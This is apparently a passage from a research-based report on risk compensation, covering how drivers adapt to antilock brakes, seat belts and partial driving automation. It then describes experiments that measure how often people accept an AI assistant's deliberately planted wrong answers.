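Private drivers adapted too, at least in some ways. In Oslo, taxis with antilock brakes followed the car in front at 2.2 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for other taxis, which is about 13 meters closer at 80 km/h. *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a test-track study in which people who had practiced with antilock brakes on wet surfaces chose to drive slightly faster, so they needed just as much distance for an emergency stop as people with standard brakes.

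The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looked for the same effect at the roadside and found no significant difference in speed. Drivers with antilock brakes were slightly faster on average at every site, but the differences could have been chance. The Oslo study found no difference in speed either, possibly because traffic was too dense for anyone to drive at the speed they wanted. A driver who can't go faster can still follow the car ahead more closely, so a study that measures only one behavior can miss the compensation.

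Evans compared crash records for seven General Motors models that had no antilock brakes in 1991 and had them as standard in 1992. On wet roads, cars with the brakes were 32% less likely to run into the car ahead but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. A car that stops shorter gives the driver behind less room, so rear impacts could offset much of the gain even if people with antilock brakes drove no differently. The models with antilock brakes also had a 39% higher risk of rolling over, relative to other crashes, and fast driving explains that increase more easily than it explains the rear impacts.

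Some drivers also misunderstood antilock brakes. Issues in Science and Technology mentions a police officer who felt the pedal vibrate during a high-speed chase and took his foot off it. This kind of mistake reduces the brakes' benefit just as compensation or a device failure would, but it is a separate cause.

Insurance data also show gains offset by losses. A Canadian analysis that Evans cites found 9% fewer claims with antilock brakes, but the average claim was 10% more severe, so the total cost was about the same (0.91 × 1.10 ≈ 1.00). In the United States, the Highway Loss Data Institute found no significant difference in the number or size of claims between 1991 models without the brakes and 1992 models with them.

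*The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009), an NHTSA study using crash data from 1995 to 2007, is the longest evaluation of antilock brakes. It mainly concluded that the brakes had close to zero net effect on fatal crashes (*ABS Doesn't Reduce Fatalities, NHTSA Report Says*, Trailer/Body Builders, 2009). But they did reduce crashes overall, by 6 to 8% according to Automotive Fleet.

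A reduction of 6 to 8%, compared with the German forecast of 10 to 15%, would mean that between 20% and 60% of the expected benefit was offset. The comparison is rough because the forecast was for severe crashes in Germany and the result is for all crashes in the United States. For fatal crashes, almost all of the expected benefit was lost. The brakes would therefore have seemed useless to anyone who counted only deaths, despite the modest reduction in crashes overall.

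### The dispute over risk homeostasis

The Munich result is about the best evidence for risk homeostasis, but drivers who simply weigh time saved against danger could also offset the entire safety gain.

In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, Evans argues that the other evidence rules out homeostasis. For most measures the offset isn't 100%, and risk varies far too much between places and over time. Deaths per mile on some rural American roads were more than nine times those on urban interstates, and the national rate was more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988. Homeostasis is about risk per hour rather than per mile, but Evans calculates that converting the figures doesn't come close to removing the differences. Within a single trip, an intersection is much more dangerous than the road on either side, and drivers can do little to equalize the risk.

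Evans grants that people in modern cars may feel about as safe as people did on country roads in 1920, but a theory about feelings does not predict how many people will crash. Vrolix adds that Wilde never explained in detail how people set their target level of risk or how to measure it.

Writers sometimes confuse homeostasis with the broader claim that drivers offset safety gains at all. Winston and colleagues, for example, cite O'Neill and Williams's 1998 rebuttal of homeostasis as an attack on the broader claim. Evans rejects homeostasis but accepts that drivers respond to many safety measures. He doubts that they all weigh time saved against danger, and finds it hard to imagine a drunk driver speeding to get home at 1:42 a.m. instead of 1:45.

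### When drivers adapt

Belts and brakes differ most in whether the driver notices a change while driving. Evans knew of no measurable response by road users to a safety change they couldn't detect. Beams inside car doors protect people in a side impact, but hardly anyone knows whether their car has them. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* makes the same contrast between better brakes, which encourage people to drive faster, and shatterproof windshields, which do not.

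Noticing a safety device is not enough to make drivers change how they drive, however. Everyone notices a seat belt, but it doesn't change how the car stops or turns, and it matters only in a crash, which most drivers rarely have. Studded tires improve grip on every icy curve. Swedish drivers who had them took a curve faster than drivers who didn't, but not fast enough to use up all the extra grip.

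Evans's explanation is that people respond more to how likely something bad is than to how bad it would be. The prospect of a $20 fine does more to control speed than the risk of death does, because the fine is a real possibility and death seems remote. A car packed with dynamite would be an exception, since even the slightest bump would be fatal. Henderson describes another exception on Econlib. His daughter, then about seven, wanted to unbuckle her belt to reach a book in the back of the car. He let her, but slowed from at least 65 mph to 55 and watched the road more closely. He responded to how severe a crash would be because he was briefly thinking about it.

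For drivers to compensate, they must also gain something by using up the added safety margin. The benefit of driving faster comes on the same trip, whereas a safety gain may mean one accident of some kind every 150 years instead of every 100, according to Issues in Science and Technology. James Hedlund gave conditions much like the OECD group's in a 2000 lecture on injury prevention. Where rules tightly control behavior, for example, people can't compensate much even if they want to.

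The researcher Elvik, whose list Vrolix also reports, adds that people respond more to the removal of a danger if they were already guarding against it. Drivers who slowed down because a road was narrow will speed up when it is widened, but drivers who never took the danger into account have no such reason to change how they drive.

Drivers also compensate when a car gets worse. In crash data that Evans cites, a seven-year-old car involved in a crash was about 30% less likely than a new one to have been hit from behind. The older car can't stop as abruptly because its brakes and tires have worn, and its driver probably allows for that.

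The table lists these conditions beside the offsets. The belt figures are Evans's judgment, and the antilock brake figures come from the rough comparison with the German forecast.

| Measure | What people notice | What they can gain by using it up | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beams in car doors | nothing | nothing | none measured |
| Seat belts | the belt, but no change in handling | little | −20% to 10% |
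| Studded tires | better grip | speed in curves | partial |
| Antilock brakes, all crashes | better control when braking | speed, shorter gaps | roughly 20% to 60% |
| Antilock brakes, fatal crashes | better control when braking | speed, shorter gaps | nearly 100% |
| Painted crosswalks | the paint | less waiting | over 100% |

A developer with no usage data yet could start from these figures. A reasonable first guess is an offset near zero for a repair that users won't notice, and an offset of half or more for one that they notice constantly and can use to save time. The guess should have a wide range, since most of these figures are rough.

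An average can also hide large differences between people. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations* used a year of national records from Israel and found more speeding tickets among cars with safety systems, but only among cars that had also received parking tickets. People who like to speed may choose better-equipped cars, so the systems need not have caused the speeding. But if they did, most of the compensation came from drivers who were already inclined to break the rules.

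## What drivers do when a car steers itself most of the time

Unlike seat belts and antilock brakes, which protect people who still do all the driving, partial driving automation steers and controls the car's speed and distance from the car ahead. The driver must keep monitoring the surroundings, "including detecting hazards and automation failures", according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates major transport accidents.

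The lawyer with her AI assistant is in much the same position as the driver. The system usually does the task correctly, and a person has to catch the errors. The driver checks by watching the road, and accepting an error can cause a crash. The driver has only seconds to catch an error, though, while the lawyer can take an afternoon. Drivers are also easier to study, because a camera can record second by second whether they are paying attention.

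### Four weeks in a Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US car insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent Volvo S90s to 29 people around Boston for four weeks each. The cars had adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows down for traffic, and Pilot Assist, which also steers to keep the car in its lane. Participants drove as they would in their own cars. Analysts watched video of the highway driving and recorded when participants had both hands off the wheel and when they were distracted by something that occupied their eyes and hands, such as eating, grooming or using a phone.

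*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) divides the drivers into three groups because Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the trials. Group A drove before either update. Group B drove after the first, which kept the automatic steering on in more places. Group C drove after the second, which made the warnings to hold the wheel more insistent. The table shows the share of highway time that drivers spent distracted.

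| Group | Driving mode | Distracted, weeks 1–2 | Distracted, weeks 3–4 | Hours observed, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no automation | 12% | 17% | 13.6 |
| A | adaptive cruise control | 8% | 10% | 0.9 |
| A | Pilot Assist | 6% | 19% | 1.0 |
| B | no automation | 13% | 10% | 9.2 |
| B | adaptive cruise control | 15% | 16% | 0.8 |
| B | Pilot Assist | 7% | 25% | 0.6 |
| C | no automation | 15% | 19% | 17.1 |
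| C | adaptive cruise control | 19% | 18% | 8.2 |
| C | Pilot Assist | 32% | 34% | 7.9 |

At first, drivers in groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, perhaps because they were watching an unfamiliar system. In the second half of the month, their distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled and rose above the level of their unassisted driving. Reagan and colleagues think the drivers had come to trust the system.

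The evidence for this increase is weak. Group B used Pilot Assist for only 0.6 hours in the second half, so its 25% amounts to about nine minutes of distraction. Nearly all of that was eating, grooming and similar activities, so a few meals could account for it. The odds of distraction rose by a factor of 4.4, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 15.8, and the increase in group A was not statistically significant. Reagan and colleagues also suggest that some people tried the system cautiously and then gave it up, which would leave the less cautious drivers in the later figures. Usage records for AI assistants can mislead in the same way, since people can stop using the assistants.

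The nine drivers in Group C were distracted from the start. They spent about a third of their time with Pilot Assist doing something besides driving, roughly twice the share when they drove without it. Together they used it for 26 hours, compared with less than six for the other 20 people combined, so they account for more than 90% of the distracted time with Pilot Assist. The system's effect on safety depends mostly on heavy users like these.

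It is hard to say what made group C different, because the researchers had changed both the recruitment and the training. Group C's drivers had to drive a minimum number of highway miles, and they heard mainly about the system's benefits, while groups A and B heard mainly about its limits. The journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), suggests that people relax sooner if they often drive on roads where the system works well. The training could have had the same effect. The stronger warnings did not keep group C attentive, but they may have shortened the time its drivers kept both hands off the wheel, which was about four seconds at a time, compared with 11 for group A late in the month.

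Adaptive cruise control alone did not produce the same disengagement. Group A was less distracted with it than without it, and for group C it made little difference. Group B was more distracted with it in the second half, at 16% compared with 10% without it, though again on less than an hour of driving. In an earlier trial with a Range Rover, drivers looked at or picked up their phones more often when cruise control was on, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). IIHS later found errors in its coding of the Volvo video, corrected them, and dropped the Range Rover results from the analysis because nobody had validated them in the same way.

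The difference is likely because a driver using only cruise control still has to steer. An AI assistant that leaves part of the work to the user may hold her attention better than one that gives her a finished brief.

### Learning the timing of a warning

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people new to partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Tesla's Autopilot used the turning force on the steering wheel to check whether drivers were paying attention. If the sensor detected too little force, the central display showed an icon, a flashing blue light and an instruction to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver did not respond, the light flashed faster and tones sounded. If the driver still did not respond, the car slowed and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

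Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, of which only 72 went past the first stage. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first-stage warnings rose from 262 per 1,000 miles to 331, about one every three miles, while the rate of escalated warnings fell from 4.2 to 1.5 per 1,000 miles.

Video from around the first-stage warnings suggests that drivers became less attentive, even though escalated warnings declined. The share of time that drivers had both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1. The shares of time they spent looking away from both the road and the display, and on activities unrelated to driving, each rose by 9 points. Once a warning ended, they took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner. They had learned how long they could ignore the wheel and how little they had to do to keep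 Autopilot on. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, blames the system for leading drivers to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

Satisfying the sensor had become a separate task from watching the road. In about half of the first-stage warnings, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor. In 3% of all warnings, the driver nudged the wheel with a knee or another part of the body. The warnings appeared on the central display, which drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before a first-stage warning and 56% of the time during it. Other required confirmations can go wrong in similar ways. For example, a developer can accept a coding tool's approval prompts without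 reading them.

Mueller and colleagues are more hopeful about the lockouts, which fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth. They take the drop as a sign that losing access to Autopilot deters serious misuse. But one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the drop is weak evidence about drivers in general.

The study also does not show whether the drivers became less safe. Analysts examined only the warnings and the ten seconds on either side of them, so they could not measure attention over whole trips. Several short lapses may be less dangerous than one long one, since the risk of a crash grows the longer a driver looks away. But if lapses are frequent enough, the moments of attention between them are of little use.

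### What the crash records show

Drivers may be more distracted without crashing more often. As Reagan and colleagues point out, eating a sandwich ought to be safer when the car is steering itself than when it isn't. Only crash records can show whether the steering assistance prevents more crashes than the added distraction causes.

In *Convenience or safety system?*, Cicchino (2024) used police reports from 17 US states to study Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. She knew which cars had partial automation but not whether it was on when they crashed. Cars with partial automation also had automatic emergency braking and lane departure prevention, which steers briefly when the car drifts out of its lane. To isolate the added effect of partial automation, she compared these cars with ones that had only the relevant emergency feature.

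On highways, Nissan Rogues with emergency braking alone ran into the car ahead 49% less often per mile than Rogues without it. For Rogues that also had partial automation, the reduction was 62%. The results on slow roads, where drivers seldom turn partial automation on, cast doubt on whether it caused the extra reduction.

| Car, crash type and road | Crash rate with partial automation, compared with the emergency feature alone | 95% confidence interval |
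|---|---|---|
| Rogue, rear-end, highways | −26% | −45% to 0% |
| Rogue, rear-end, limit of 35 mph or less | −43% | −59% to −20% |
| Rogue, lane departure, highways | −25% | −44% to 0% |
| Rogue, lane departure, limit of 35 mph or less | −31% | −49% to −7% |
| Rogue, lane departure, highways in the dark | −43% | −65% to −6% |
| BMW, lane departure, highways | −11% | −32% to +17% |

The difference in these crashes was at least as large on slow roads as on highways, where partial automation should have the largest effect, so something else about the cars or their owners probably explains much of it. Headlights may explain some of it, since Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have good ones and the difference in lane departures was greatest in the dark. But according to IIHS (2024), better headlights reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by only about 15%, well short of 43%.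 People who paid extra for the system may also have been more careful drivers, and comparisons of cars with and without airbags have the same problem.

The slow-road comparison also has a weakness, because Cicchino knew how many miles the cars had traveled but not on which roads. Owners of cars with partial automation may do more of their driving on highways, which would give them more highway crashes and fewer slow-road crashes per total mile driven, even if the system had no effect. This would hide any real benefit on highways and make the system appear to help on slow roads, which could produce the pattern in the table.

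Insurance claims are consistent with Cicchino's conclusion. Nissan Rogues with emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and partial automation brought no further reduction. It brought no significant further reduction on BMWs either. However, the claims came from all kinds of roads, so a benefit confined to highways would be hard to detect.

### Why the benefit is hard to find

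As with airbags, the lack of a clear benefit could mean that drivers offset a real gain by changing their behavior, or that there was little gain to offset. With partial automation, another possible explanation is that drivers seldom turned the system on.

Drivers vary widely in how much they let the car steer. Cicchino cites an earlier analysis in which Volvo drivers had Pilot Assist on for between 0.2% and 65% of their highway miles. Among General Motors cars with Super Cruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, 28% had never been driven with it on.

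If a system prevented 20% of the relevant crashes whenever it was on, and drivers used it for 20% of their highway miles, highway crashes of that kind would fall by only 4%. If distraction instead made those crashes 20% more likely while the system was on, they would rise by 4%. Both results are well within the BMW interval, which runs from a 32% decrease to a 17% increase. We therefore can't tell from Cicchino's data whether a system used this little is useful or harmful.

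Partial automation may also have only a small direct effect on crashes. Emergency braking already prevents about half of rear-end crashes, and partial automation depends on similar sensors with similar blind spots. The crashes it could address, rear-end crashes and unintentional lane departures on interstate highways, made up only 6% of US police-reported crashes in 2021. If drivers used partial automation for half of their interstate miles and it never failed, it would prevent about 3% of all police-reported crashes, including some that emergency features would have prevented anyway.

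Without a separate estimate of the direct effect, nobody can calculate an offset share for partial automation. Crash investigations show, however, that overreliance can be deadly. The NTSB (2026) concluded that it contributed to two crashes in 2024 in which Fords using the hands-free system BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles. Shepardson reported for Reuters that three people died and that neither Ford driver tried to brake. One driver was impaired by alcohol, though, and might have crashed without BlueCruise. Investigators also can't examine the crashes that a system prevented, so they can't determine its net effect from the crashes that happened.

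Newer systems may do better than the ones Cicchino studied, which were between five and 11 years old when she published, but the largest recent study offers little sign of it. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), from PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and the US road safety regulator, used data on 98 million vehicles up to model year 2023. Cars with lane keeping assistance, another name for lane departure prevention, ran off the road 5.3% less often than cars with no lane features. For cars that also had lane centering, the continuous steering used in partial automation, the figure was 4.4%. For crashes with moderate or worse injuries, the reductions were 9.2% without lane centering and 10.6% with it. Neither difference is large enough to show that lane centering helped or hurt, and the researchers did not know whether drivers had it on.

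Studies published in 2026 do not settle what drivers do when a car steers itself most of the time. The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI, 2026) matched about 12 million General Motors vehicles from model years 2020 to 2024 with more than 700,000 crashes. CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026) gives headline results for emergency features, with 57% fewer injury crashes for emergency braking and 14% fewer for lane keeping. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) found that cars with lane centering and other lane features were overrepresented in road-departure crashes among drivers aged 65 and over. This may reflect a weakness in the systems or in how older people use them, but it doesn't show whether the systems prevent crashes.

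### Why emergency braking leaves less room for adaptation

The evidence for emergency braking is much stronger. Cicchino measured crashes per mile and found a 49% reduction in rear-end crashes on highways. PARTS compared how often cars hit the vehicle ahead with how often another vehicle hit them from behind, and also found a 49% reduction. Both figures include any changes in how drivers behaved in response to the brakes. The reduction was larger in newer cars (52% for model years 2021 to 2023, compared with 46% for 2015 to 2017), so drivers do not seem to have offset the improvement by driving less carefully.

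With partial automation, drivers can see how well the system works on every mile, and they get an immediate reward for looking away. Automatic emergency braking gives them little to adapt to. It acts only when a crash is imminent, so most trips feel the same as they would without it. It doesn't free drivers' hands, and they can take advantage of it only by risking a sudden, violent stop. Antilock brakes also work only at certain moments, but drivers can feel them and bring them on at will by braking hard.

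Drivers may still adapt somewhat to emergency braking. If it would have prevented 60% of rear-end crashes with unchanged driving, a net reduction of 49% would mean that adaptation offset about 18% of the benefit. Drivers can also switch emergency braking off. According to Shepardson, the NTSB criticized Ford for allowing this while people use BlueCruise, when an inattentive driver needs it most.

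The closest equivalent for the lawyer would be software that looks up every citation when she files a brief and blocks the filing only if a cited case does not exist. She would seldom notice it, so she would have little reason to change how she works. She might change if the developer advertised the software as a reason to stop checking citations.

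## Measuring whether users accept wrong answers and keep right ones

Researchers can't directly observe whether someone believes an AI assistant's answer. Instead, they have people answer questions with an assistant that is sometimes wrong on purpose, and measure the share of its wrong answers that people adopt. Developers need this number for the harm formula and can't get it from a benchmark.

### A first answer, an output and a final answer

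The standard procedure comes from older research on how people take advice from each other. A participant answers a question on her own, sees the assistant's output, and then gives a final answer. The output is either right or contains a planted error. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance, and 20 of them used this sequence for at least some of their tests.

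Suppose the lawyer reads 20 earlier decisions and has to say, yes or no, whether each one supports her client. The assistant is right about 16 and wrong about 4. Her final answers can be sorted into a two-by-two table.

| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She accepts its answer | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| She rejects its answer | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 16 | 4 | 20 |

Her overreliance is the share of wrong outputs she accepted, 2 out of 4, or 50%. Her underreliance is the share of right outputs she rejected, 2 out of 16, or 12.5%. A simple measure of selective reliance is the share of right outputs she accepted minus the share of wrong outputs she accepted, 87.5% − 50%, or 37.5 points. If it were zero, she would be accepting right and wrong outputs at the same rate.

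Overall, she accepted 16 of 20 outputs, or 80%. Two colleagues could have the same overall rate and very different results.

| Lawyer | Overall reliance | Overreliance | Underreliance | Selective reliance | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (above) | 80% | 50% | 13% | 38 points | 16 of 20 |
| B | 80% | 0% | 0% | 100 points | 20 of 20 |
| C | 80% | 100% | 25% | −25 points | 12 of 20 |

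Lawyer B accepts every right answer and no wrong ones, while Lawyer C accepts every wrong answer and rejects four right ones. They accept answers equally often, so a developer who records only that rate would see no difference between them.

Comparing people's first and final answers shows whether the assistant changed them. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when a person's first answer already agrees with the advice. Suppose lawyer A's first answers matched 10 of the 16 right outputs and one of the four wrong ones. She then switched to the assistant's answer on four of the six right outputs she had disagreed with, and on one of the three wrong ones. She accepted two wrong outputs in total, but one of them matched her own first answer.

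*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two measures that use only these disagreements. Relative AI reliance is how often she gave up a wrong answer for a right output (4 of 6). Relative self-reliance is how often she kept a right answer when the output was wrong (2 of 3). These are the right measures for finding out what the assistant changed. The harm formula should use the plain 50%, because a wrong answer hurts her client whether or not she thought of it first.

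First answers also show how much the lawyer and the assistant add to each other, a comparison that *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) recommends. Lawyer A was right 13 times on her own and 16 times with help, but the assistant alone was also right 16 times. If she had always sided with whichever of them was right, she would have been right 19 times.

The procedure may understate overreliance, because having to give a first answer makes people think before they see the assistant's output. At work, they often ask the assistant first. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing people who have an assistant with people who don't, but they then can't tell which individual answers the assistant changed.

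### More correct answers without better judgment

A change to an assistant can raise users' accuracy without helping them recognize its errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. An AI system gave a verdict on each car, and the researchers chose the cars so that it was right 75% of the time. One group saw only this verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photos and on the technical details, with an explanation for each.

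| | Verdict only | Verdict, parts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Selective reliance | 11.6 points | 12.8 points |
| Correct final answers | 61.8% | 66.9% |

People with the fuller display got more answers right, mainly because they agreed with the system more often and the system was usually right. Their tendency to accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones hardly changed. Someone who accepted every verdict would have scored 75%, better than either group.

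Showing participants the separate verdicts raised acceptance when the verdicts agreed and did not change decisions when they disagreed. Participants apparently took agreement as a sign that the system was right, but Mishra and colleagues had arranged the cars so that the system was right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed.

With the fuller display, people rejected about seven fewer right verdicts per 100 cars and accepted two more wrong ones. That is an improvement unless accepting a wrong verdict does more than 3.6 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. For the lawyer it easily could, since rejecting a real case may lose her one argument, while citing an invented one may bring a penalty from the court.

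### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested whether people accept a chatbot's answers in three experiments, with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials in all. The experiments used seven puzzles that invite a quick mistake. For example, if a shirt and a scarf cost $55 together and the shirt costs $50 more than the scarf, many people say the scarf costs $5, but it costs $2.50. Participants could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on the others, each time with a short explanation.

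In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People who had it solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. Access to right answers raised accuracy by 25 points, and access to wrong ones lowered it by 14 (the paper's abstract gives 15). People consulted the chatbot only a little over half the time, and these figures include the puzzles on which they didn't.

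The acceptance rates below cover only the puzzles on which participants opened the chat.

| Experiment and condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Selective reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 13 points |
| 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 6 points |
| 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −5 points |
| 3, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 8 points |
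| 3, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 35 points |

The rate at which people accept wrong answers depends on which experiments and puzzles are counted. The often-quoted "four out of five" is the 79.8% from the first experiment. The rate is 73.2% when all three experiments are pooled. On another 19.7% of the pooled trials, people rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle, and on the remaining 7.1% they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong. These rates exclude puzzles on which people never asked the chat. If the first experiment's rate includes every puzzle for which the chat would have given a wrong answer, it falls to about 42%.

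Even the 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence. Shaw and Nave did not record people's first answers, and many people would have given the chatbot's wrong answer anyway. The drop in accuracy gives a better estimate. If the chatbot affected accuracy only when people opened it, the 14-point drop came from the 53% of puzzles on which they did, or 27 points on those puzzles. So a wrong output replaced a right answer on roughly a quarter of the puzzles on which people opened the chatbot.

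Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of AI answers "cognitive surrender", but it can still leave people better off overall. If people kept accepting answers at the rates in the first experiment, a chatbot that was wrong 10% of the time would raise the share of puzzles solved from 46% to 67%. It would lower that share only if it were wrong more than about 64% of the time. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful, which is reasonable for puzzles but not for drug dosages.

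The third experiment tested whether people could do better. Half of the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned right after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group, and accepted slightly more of the right ones, so they relied on the chatbot more selectively. Because Shaw and Nave introduced payment and feedback together, the experiment can't separate their effects. Payment may have made people try harder, while feedback showed them that the chatbot was often wrong.

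People given payment and feedback rejected wrong answers twice as often as those given neither, but they still solved fewer puzzles when the chatbot was set to be wrong than they did alone. They solved 64.2% of the puzzles without the chatbot and 45.5% with it, a loss of 19 percentage points. Without payment or feedback, the loss was 12 points (from 42.4% to 30.7%). The difference between the two losses could be chance, since each person attempted only one puzzle without the chatbot. But these results provide no evidence that payment and feedback reduced the harm from wrong answers.

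### Film trivia and "I don't know"

The Next Web's 2026 article *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* also reported that people's willingness to say "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3%. This and other news reports described *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), which covers five experiments with 3,132 people. The reported figures come from different experiments: the fall from 44% to 3% is from a replication of the first, the rise in confidence is from the next experiment, and the fall in accuracy is from several combined.

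In each experiment, participants answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always decline to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues chose details that people rarely write about online, so that the assistant, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always invent an answer. Some participants had no assistant and others could consult it. In the last experiment, its answer appeared without their asking.

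In the fourth experiment, with 843 people, those without the assistant answered 28% of the questions correctly, declined to answer 32%, and got 40% wrong. With the assistant, people answered 11% correctly, declined 2%, and got 87% wrong. Some of those who followed the assistant must have given up answers they would have got right, so it did more than fill gaps in their knowledge.

In the same experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues also tried paying people 10 cents for each right answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one. This reduced how often people consulted the assistant from 5.3 questions out of six to 4.5, and the share of wrong answers fell from 87% to 76%. People can therefore consult the assistant less when errors cost them money, but such small sums did not reduce their use of it much.

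The two-by-two table leaves out the option to decline to answer. A lawyer who rejects an output may then answer wrongly herself, or she may leave the point out of her brief, which is often safer. A test of an assistant in medicine or law should count these responses separately.

The assistant was almost never right, so the design measures only overreliance and can't show whether people would have accepted right answers more readily than wrong ones. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants weren't delegating sensibly, since relying on wrong advice made them worse off. But participants didn't know that the questions were meant to make the assistant fail. Someone who has found assistants mostly reliable has a good reason to trust one about a film. GPT-5.5 and other leading models of the time often got the easier questions right.

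### What people say about trust and confidence

Asking people how much they trust an assistant is a poor substitute for planting errors in its answers, though it is much easier. Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. Someone may rate a system highly just because it tends to agree with her.

Trust predicts how much people accept. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, a participant whose trust score was one standard deviation above average had about 3.5 times the odds of accepting a wrong answer after opening the chat. But they measured trust after the puzzles, so using the chatbot may have affected the trust scores. A user with high trust could also resemble either lawyer B or lawyer C, depending on which outputs she accepts.

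Acceptance can also change while trust stays the same. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which features of the task changed how much people relied on an AI system but not how much they reported trusting it. It also cites studies in which prompting people to think harder reduced overreliance, although they liked the system less. A developer who surveyed users after adding such a prompt might remove it even though it was reducing overreliance.

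Users' confidence is even more misleading. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, average confidence was 65% without the chatbot and 77% with it, and it did not fall reliably among people who had received more wrong answers. In their third experiment, which measured confidence on each puzzle separately, people were about equally confident whether the chatbot was set to be right or wrong. In the film study, confidence rose more, from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale, among people whose assistant was nearly always wrong. They may have been reporting their confidence in the assistant, since the question did not distinguish its knowledge from their own.

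### When people abandon an algorithm

Older research found that people can also rely too little on algorithms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people "erroneously" avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Avoiding a flawed tool is a mistake only when the alternative is worse, as when a forecaster gives up a model that is wrong 20% of the time for her own judgment, which is wrong 30% of the time. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, in which people prefer an algorithm's judgment to a human's. Shaw and Nave cite both findings and say the preference for algorithms occurs in structured tasks.

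The two tendencies are compatible because people can prefer an algorithm until they notice it making a mistake. The film study did not show participants the correct answers, so they had little chance to notice the assistant's mistakes and develop an aversion to it.

There is limited evidence that people become strongly averse to a chatbot after seeing its errors. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people who received feedback saw many of their answers marked wrong after following the chatbot, but they still accepted more of its right answers than people without feedback. However, these rates cover only puzzles on which people opened the chat, so they would exclude anyone who had stopped using it.

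Underreliance can occur without any visible error. In the car experiment, people rejected more than a quarter of the right verdicts, and their rejections introduced twice as many mistakes as they corrected. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes two experiments in which 89 people received advice from seven artificial advisers of varying skill and confidence. The advice improved their decisions, but less than it could have, partly because they gave too much weight to their own judgment. The advisers were simulated profiles, and people may respond differently to a chatbot that explains its answers in fluent prose.

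*The Decision to Verify* (2026) notes that researchers have studied underreliance too little, although it can do as much harm as overreliance. Overreliance is much better documented, partly because researchers have designed more chatbot experiments to find it. Experiments like the film study add to the imbalance because they give participants hardly any right answers to reject. It is still unclear whether seeing errors drives people away from chatbots.

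### Why acceptance rates may not carry over to everyday use

Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, and the film assistant was almost always wrong. On the hard questions of the AA-Omniscience benchmark, the four leading models compared earlier were wrong in only 4% to 21% of the answers they gave. People who notice frequent errors may become more suspicious than they would be of an assistant that is wrong once a week. Such experiments could therefore underestimate overreliance in everyday use.

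Researchers plant so many errors because it lets them measure overreliance with fewer outputs. To estimate overreliance to within five percentage points, they need responses to about 400 wrong outputs. That takes 800 outputs if half are wrong, but 8,000 if 5% are wrong. They need more if many of the responses come from the same people.

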